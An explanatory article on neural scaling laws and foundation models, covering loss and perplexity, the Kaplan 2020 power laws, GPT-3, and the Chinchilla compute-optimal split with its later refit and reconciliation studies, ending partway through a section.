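# Scaling laws and foundation models: how AI improves with scale, and what follows when many applications share one model

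## What are scaling laws and foundation models?

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, that predict how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used as the common base for many products. Scaling laws are a large part of the reason companies build foundation models, because the laws let a developer estimate how well a model will perform before paying for an expensive training run.

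Most of the evidence on both comes from language models, which are programs that predict text.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model reads and predicts text in pieces called *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

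Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces training with a one-parameter example. Someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 17 heads. If p is the probability of heads on each toss, the probability of that outcome is 1140 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)³. This is about 0.001 for a fair coin and reaches its maximum, about 0.24, at p = 0.85, so 0.85 is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Training a language model also seeks the parameter values that make the data most probable, but with billions of parameters and an enormous library of text. Nobody can solve for these values directly, so the training program adjusts them in small steps. At each step, it feeds the model a batch of text, measures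 how badly the model predicted it, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest commercial models need far more, though perhaps less than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report,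 IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The text itself contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label the data, which is why pretraining can use so much of it. The original scaling laws concern this stage. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes later and rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a computer program that passes its tests. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that in the RL stage models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

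### Loss and perplexity

*Loss* is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026) explains the procedure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like" (these probabilities are invented). The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 2.07. A token that the model predicted with certainty would add nothing to the total. The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and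 logarithms turn that product into a sum. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as making the text more probable, as with the coin.

A loss can also be converted back into a probability. An average loss of 1.0 means that the model gave the true next token a typical probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and a loss of 0.8 means about 0.45. The typical probability is a geometric mean, since a model will be nearly sure of many tokens and badly wrong about a few. These losses are close to those of real models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for its latest models.

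The increase from 0.37 to 0.45 applies to every token, so it compounds. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.8 gives the true text a probability almost 500 million times higher than a model with a loss of 1.0 does.

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.0 is a perplexity of 2.72 and a loss of 0.8 is a perplexity of 2.23. A model with a perplexity of 2.23 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.23 equally likely tokens.

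Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model can't score well by memorising it.

No model can bring the loss to zero. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 85 percent of the time still cannot foresee any particular toss, and the best possible predictor has an average loss of about 0.42 per toss, against 0.69 for someone who assumes a fair coin. Text is similar, since what a person has written so far rarely determines the next word. The loss that remains even for the best possible predictor is called the *irreducible loss*. A formula gives its value for the coin, but nobody knows its value for text, which OpenAI lists among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

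Comparisons between laboratories also need care, because OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code and other developers test on other data. The blogger thezvi adds, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that a different tokenizer also gives a different score. If a tokenizer treated "really like" in the chocolate sentence as a single token, the sentence would be exactly as probable as before, but the same total loss would be averaged over two predictions instead of three. The loss would rise from 2.07 to 3.11 even though the model was no worse.

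### What a power law is

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another quantity by a fixed factor. For loss and compute, the formula is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the part of the loss above the floor, C is compute, a is a constant, and b is the *exponent*, which determines how quickly L falls as compute grows. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute reduces L to 80 percent of its previous value, b is about 0.097.

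| Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss above the floor | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Logarithm of compute (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.097 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2 | −0.194 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 3 | −0.291 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4 | −0.388 |

Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, and halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,300 times as much compute. On ordinary axes the relation is a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, so it is hard to judge by eye where it is heading. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log L = log a − b × log C, a straight line with slope −b. Each increase of 1 in log C lowers log L by 0.097. Charts of scaling laws nearly always have logarithmic axes because a straight line is easier to read.

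The line is straight only for the loss above the floor. If the floor in this example were 0.5, the total loss would be 1.50, 1.30, 1.14, 1.01 and 0.91, and on logarithmic axes those points would form a curve that gradually flattens. So a researcher who estimates the floor wrongly will also get the slope wrong.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models follows power laws in parameters, data and compute. Researchers can therefore train many small models, fit a law to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger run before committing the compute to it (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). In the table, the runs at 1, 10 and 100 units would have been enough to predict the loss of 0.41 at 10,000. The forecast assumes that the line continues beyond the last measurement, which the fit alone cannot guarantee.

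### What a foundation model is

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by more than 100 people at Stanford University. The report defines a foundation model as any model that trains on broad data, generally without human labels, and that others can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Its early examples were Google's language model BERT, GPT-3, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text.

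*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) summarises the importance of these models in two words. *Emergence* means that a behaviour arises from training without anyone having designed it. *Homogenization* means that many applications come to share the same methods and, eventually, the same model. According to the paper, both had been growing for three decades.

| Stage | What emerges from the data | What applications share |
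|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | The way to perform a task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features of the input that matter for the task | The type of network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Whole abilities, such as learning from a prompt | The model itself |

The standard example of emergence is GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could get GPT-3 to take on a new task just by describing it in ordinary language, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor expected. The Stanford definition of emergence requires only that nobody built the ability in, though other writers often reserve the word for abilities that appear suddenly at a certain size.

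Homogenization was already well advanced in 2021, when almost all the leading language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT. An improvement to one of these models could quickly benefit everything built on it, but a bias or security flaw could spread the same way. Bommasani and colleagues worried most about the combination of the two properties, since developers were building widely on models whose abilities and failures nobody fully understood. *Foundation models*, from the engineering society IEEE, describes the category by the same two properties.

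The name was chosen because a foundation is unfinished on its own, and whatever stands on it depends on its quality. In *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a follow-up from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang add that they avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI. They also note that large language models are only one kind of foundation model. Others work with images, speech, proteins or molecules.

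In everyday speech, people tend not to distinguish between base models, finished models and foundation models. A *base model* is the result of pretraining. It continues text, and if given a question it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. A *finished model* has also gone through the later stages of training, including RL, and will answer the question. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later training lets the model access it. Both kinds are foundation models under the Stanford definition, since others can adapt either.

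A *downstream application* is a product or service built on a foundation model, often one from another company, called the *provider*. One example is GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which started out on OpenAI's Codex model. An application usually also contains other parts, such as instructions, filters, connections to databases, and the software that lets the model use tools, which Raschka calls the harness. Bommasani and colleagues stress that these additions matter for safety, because a model that can produce abusive text might be tolerable inside a product that screens its output. So testing the model alone cannot settle whether a product is safe, and testing one product reveals little about another.

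The cost of training connects scaling laws to foundation models. Scaling laws make a very large training run less risky, because a developer can forecast the model's loss, though not its revenue, before spending the money. But the exponent is small, so a substantial improvement costs more than almost any single use could repay. A hypothetical $500 million training run would be absurd for a company that only wants to sort its customers' letters, but spread over 5,000 applications it costs $100,000 each. Bommasani and Liang point out that developers can spread the cost of making a model more robust or less biased in the same way, but that the shared model also becomes a single point of failure for every application that depends on it.

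## How does a model's loss fall as it gets more parameters, data and compute?

### Learning curves before 2020

Long before anyone trained a large language model, researchers drew *learning curves*, charts of a model's error against the amount of training data. Statistical theory predicted that error would follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so four times as much data would at least halve it. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words on up to a billion words of text, and the errors appeared to follow a power law. But the few experiments of this kind each covered a single task.

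Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each training set into subsets that roughly doubled in size, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For every subset they searched for the best model size, and they scored all the models on the same held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, with exponents well below the theoretical values.

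| Task | What counts as error | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066–0.070 | 4–5% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | 19% |
| Classifying images | Wrong labels | 0.309 | 19% |

Language models improved the slowest with more data. At these rates, halving the error in image classification takes about nine times as much data, while halving the loss of a model that predicts words takes at least 20,000 times as much.

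The power law does not hold at every dataset size. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, the curve must eventually flatten at the irreducible loss, though none of the real tasks reached that point.

Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the error at every data size but did not change the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words had the same exponent to within about 1 percent. This made scale attractive, because new designs depend on what they call "unreliable epiphany", while more data brings a gain that a developer can calculate. Later work showed that the finding does not hold for every design. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and report that some designs improve erratically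 as they grow and that one, ALBERT, gets worse.

These experiments varied the amount of data and adjusted the model size to suit it. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gave a single formula for error as a function of both model size and amount of data.

### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues studied only text, but over a much wider range of sizes. Their models, nearly all Transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors), ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers, because the results fell on a cleaner line without them. The team trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and held back another 660 million tokens for testing.

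Loss depends on parameters, data and compute all at once, and a shortage of any one can hide the effect of the other two. The team therefore had to make sure that only one was in short supply at a time:

- **Parameters.** They trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had almost stopped falling. Except perhaps for the very largest, none of the models *overfitted*, meaning that none learned its training text so closely that it predicted new text worse. The supply of text was therefore not holding them back.
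- **Data.** They trained one large model, with about 700 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer improved.
- **Compute.** For each amount of compute, they looked across all the model sizes and took the lowest loss that any of them had reached. They then corrected for batch size, the amount of text a model reads before each adjustment, because large batches save time but waste some compute.

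The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so the parameter count was a good summary of a model's size.

### The three laws

Each law gives the loss as L = (k / x)ᵃ, where x is the quantity in short supply (parameters, data or compute), a is the exponent, and k is a constant that depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning.

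| Quantity in short supply | k | Exponent a | Cut in loss from doubling | Cut in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute, in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | 1 million times |

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, k / x is about 59,000, and 59,000 to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.3. (This is not comparable with the losses below 1 that OpenAI reported in 2026, which come from computer code.) Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.076, or 0.949, a cut of about 5 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10 to the power −0.050, or 0.891, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 1/0.050, or 2²⁰, times as much compute,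 which is just over a million times. This figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived a compute exponent of 0.054 from their other fits, and at that value halving the loss would take about 380,000 times as much compute.

Compute has the smallest exponent because a developer must divide it between a larger model and more tokens. Under the division the paper recommends, ten times the compute is enough to train a model about 5.4 times larger. By the first law, the increase in model size alone would cut the loss by 12 percent, close to the 11 percent in the table.

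None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the lines would have to level off, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

A joint formula covers the cases in between, where both parameters and data matter:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁷⁴ + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]⁰·¹⁰³

The first term inside the brackets reflects the shortage of parameters and the second the shortage of data. The formula reduces to the law for parameters if data is unlimited, and to the law for data if the model's size is unlimited. The outer exponent is 0.103 here but 0.095 in the table, which gives an idea of how precisely the experiments measured these numbers.

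For example, a model with a billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.37. Doubling the parameters would cut that loss by 4 percent, while doubling the data would cut it by only 1 percent. If the same model is trained on 220 million tokens, its predicted loss is 3.22. Doubling the data would then cut the loss by 6.5 percent, and doubling the parameters would cut it by less than 0.2 percent. The fit was good except on the smallest subset, which had about 20 million tokens.

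### Why such small exponents mattered

A 5 percent cut in loss compounds over every token. For the model with a loss of 2.3, it makes a 100-token passage about 100,000 times as probable.

The laws held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute, six in parameters and just over two in data, which made it reasonable to forecast large runs from small ones. A power law also fitted the results better than the alternatives Kaplan and colleagues tried, such as a logarithm. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

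GPT-3 tested the forecast within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. As a rough check, GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop-days of compute, for which the earlier 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the line that Brown and colleagues fitted to their own models gives 1.73, even though they trained on a somewhat different mix of text.

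*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records one participant's remark that the growth of models' abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". The remark goes beyond the evidence, because scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is different from its abilities.

### The advice to build bigger models

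The 2020 paper also recommended how to use a growing compute budget, based on a formula that expresses the loss during training as the sum of two terms. The first is the loss the model would reach if training continued indefinitely, which falls slowly with model size (exponent 0.077). The second is the additional loss that further training would remove, which falls quickly with the number of training steps (exponent 0.76).

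For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model gets fewer training steps, so the first term falls and the second rises. Their total is lowest when the second term is 0.077 / 0.76 of the first, or about 10 percent. Developers at the time usually trained until the second term was about 2 percent of the first. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped at 10 percent instead, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

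The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is about five times larger and is trained on about twice as many tokens. The paper's summary was "Big models may be more important than big data."

This is consistent with the exponents, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they seem to contradict it at first, since loss falls faster with data (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). The data exponent describes a model that can reread a limited collection of text until it stops improving. When deciding how to spend a compute budget, the question is whether to process more tokens, and by the training formula the gain from doing so soon becomes small.

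Brown and colleagues write that, because of this analysis, they made the GPT-3 models much larger than usual and trained them on many fewer tokens. The largest, GPT-3 itself, was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. The team had enough text to train for longer, since training used less than half of the main web collection they had prepared. A smaller GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with only 355 million.

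Kaplan and colleagues noted in the 2020 paper that their compute rule could not hold indefinitely. To avoid overfitting, a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times as much data, but the rule gives it only about twice as much. They estimated that the two trends would conflict at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of that estimate.

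### Images, video and mathematics

Much of the same team then tested whether the pattern held for data other than text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, captioned images, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They turned each kind of data into a sequence of tokens (a small image, for instance, became a list of colour values) and trained the model to predict the next token. They also added a constant to the formula, representing the minimum loss.

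| Data | Fitted floor (loss per token) | Compute exponent | Cut in loss above the floor from ten times the compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% | 0.69 |
| Text | None found | 0.048 | 10% (of the whole loss) | 0.73 |

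The tiny images gave the clearest test, because the models could get close to the floor, a total loss of about 602 per image. Models with around a billion parameters came within a few units of it and still followed the power law. When the team adapted its 32 × 32 image models to classify photographs, their classification error kept falling with model size even after the original loss had almost levelled off.

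Larger models did better on math problems harder than any in their training data, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

The fitted floors are less reliable than the power laws. The answer to a mathematics problem follows entirely from the question, so the true floor is zero, but the fits gave 0.14 when the team varied compute and 0.28 when it varied model size. A fitted floor is the loss that a particular set of models seems to be approaching, which may not be the lowest loss possible. For text, even the GPT-3 results were not enough for a meaningful estimate of the floor.

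### What still stands

The central finding, that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, has held up for text and for other kinds of data. The most widely used formula today adds a constant minimum loss to one power-law term for parameters and another for data. Why loss behaves this way is still unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

The promise that cheap experiments would predict expensive ones has held up less well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that experiments now make up most of the cost of developing a model, rather than final training runs. They blame poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the model at each step. Small models are very sensitive to these settings.

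Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. They needed 256 to estimate one accurately. Even then, they warn, small errors grow when a researcher extrapolates to much larger models, so small runs are better for predicting which design will perform best than for predicting its exact loss.

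The advice to put most new compute into larger models was wrong. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so GPT-3 and other early models had trained on too little text for their size. The compute exponent of 0.050 depends on the earlier split of compute between parameters and data, so it needs correcting too. Henighan and colleagues had found nearly the same rule for model size in every kind of data, but they used much the same method each time, so the agreement between their results was weak evidence that the rule was right.

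## How should a fixed amount of compute be split between model size and data?

A developer usually knows the compute budget for a large model in advance, since it depends on how many chips are available and for how long. Because C ≈ 6ND, the budget fixes the product of parameters and tokens but not the split between them. The compute that trains 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens could also train 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A model that is too small cannot represent all the patterns in its training text, and one that is too large can't be trained on enough text to learn them. The *compute-optimal* split is the one in between that gives the lowest loss for the budget.

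Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer would then train a model about three times larger on about three times as many tokens. Most researchers call this result the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained to test it.

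### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split from these runs.

In one method, the team trained models of many sizes four times each, with token budgets that differed by up to a factor of 16, and tracked the loss as each run used more compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the model with the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law for how the best model's size grows with compute.

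Another method compared runs that used the same amount of compute. The team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. On a chart of loss against model size, the runs at each budget form a valley. The team fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget.

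They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best split from that.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth in parameters with ten times the compute | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Equal-cost runs | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
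| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

Equal-compute runs on other data gave similar results, with a parameter exponent of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code. In a direct test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.9 billion parameters, the size the new rule recommended, reached a lower loss than one with 4.7 billion, the size the 2020 rule recommended.

### Deriving the optimum

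The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the irreducible loss, A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too few tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents α and β from data. The best split for a budget C takes four steps of calculus.

1. Replace D with C/(6N), so that only N can vary: L = E + A × N⁻ᵅ + B × (6N/C)ᵝ.
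2. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero: −αA × N⁻ᵅ⁻¹ + βB × (6/C)ᵝ × Nᵝ⁻¹ = 0.
3. Multiply by N and rearrange: α × (A/Nᵅ) = β × (B/Dᵝ).
4. Solve for N, and then for D: N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G is (αA/βB) to the power 1/(α+β).

The equation in step 3 means that, at the best split, making the model 1 percent larger lowers the loss by as much as the matching 1 percent cut in tokens raises it.

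If α and β are equal, both exponents in step 4 are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every compute budget. If α and β differ, that number changes as the budget grows.

Substituting the results of step 4 into the formula shows that, when a developer always chooses the best split, both shortage terms shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the best available estimates of α and β, 0.348 and 0.366, that exponent is −0.178. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

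This is much smaller than the million-fold increase in the 2020 law, but that law described the whole loss, and this increase halves only the part above the floor. For a budget the size of Chinchilla's, the formula puts the floor at 1.82 and the remainder at 0.16, so halving the remainder would lower the total loss by about 4 percent.

### The error in the published constants

The Chinchilla paper gives different estimates of α and β from those above. Its constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these constants, the best model for a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP had 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion based on the training curves. The gap widened with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimated optimal dataset was 21 trillion tokens based on the training curves, 27 trillion based on the equal-compute runs and 94 trillion based on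 the formula.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the disagreement to mistakes in the fit. They worked at the research group Epoch AI and did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a chart in the original paper. The position of each dot gave the run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The team excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

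| | Published constants | Refitted constants (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for parameters, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Best size at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 40 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 |

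The main mistake was that Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the program searching for the best constants stop too soon. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an oddly narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably had fewer than 500.

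Errors of this kind are hard to notice at the scale of the experiments. The published and refitted constants both give a predicted loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. But for a model with a trillion parameters, the compute-optimal amount of training data is 94 trillion tokens under the published constants and about 16 trillion under the refitted ones.

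### Twenty tokens per parameter

With the fit corrected, all three methods give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which has become a common rule of thumb. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, N² is 8.3 × 10²², so N is about 290 billion parameters and D is about 5.8 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection from the training curves is nearly the same, at 5.9 trillion tokens and 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 280 billion parameters.

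The refitted formula also gives the cost of missing the optimum. The table compares five ways to spend 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too few tokens | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.5 trillion | 313 | 0.132 | 0.046 | 0.178 |
| 35 billion | 2.7 trillion | 78 | 0.104 | 0.059 | 0.163 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.157 |
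| 140 billion | 690 billion | 5 | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.162 |
| 280 billion | 340 billion | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.176 |

For a fixed amount of compute, loss changes little when model size is near its best value. A model with half or twice the best number of parameters has only about 3 percent more loss above the irreducible floor. At four times the best size, it has 12 percent more. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a developer using the best split could match that larger model's loss with about half the compute.

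The formula probably underestimates how much extreme splits increase the loss. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded were all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

In early 2022 the largest language models all had far more parameters than would have given the lowest loss for their training compute, because developers had kept making models bigger while training them on about the same amount of text.

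| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Gopher was DeepMind's own model, so Hoffmann and colleagues could make a close comparison. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as many tokens.

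Chinchilla did better on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, against 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in 4. On BIG-bench, a collection of 62 tasks, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on most of the tests they shared. Because Chinchilla is smaller, it also needs less memory and compute each time someone uses it.

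The better split may not account for all of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher. Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources. On WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference in loss of about 0.08. The refitted formula predicts a gap of less than 0.03 from the split alone, but WikiText differs from the text used to fit the formula. Chinchilla was also trained on much more text, which may have included some of the test articles, as Hoffmann and colleagues note.

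Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs at full scale and none at intermediate scales. They also saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, so their advice might lead to models that are slightly too large.

### Why the 2020 study got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down, which left the losses of those runs higher than they should have been. Two studies from 2024 tested this explanation and found it accounts for little of the difference.

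In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. They started with settings close to those of the 2020 study and corrected them step by step.

| Training setup | Parameter exponent, OpenWebText2 | Parameter exponent, RefinedWeb |
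|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, without lowering the rate during the run | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then corrected for batch size. When Porian and colleagues made a similar correction alone, they got 0.72.)

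The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team ignored the compute this takes, which made small models appear to need much less compute than they did. In the new study, leaving it out understates the total by about 10 percent for the larger models and about 90 percent for the smallest.

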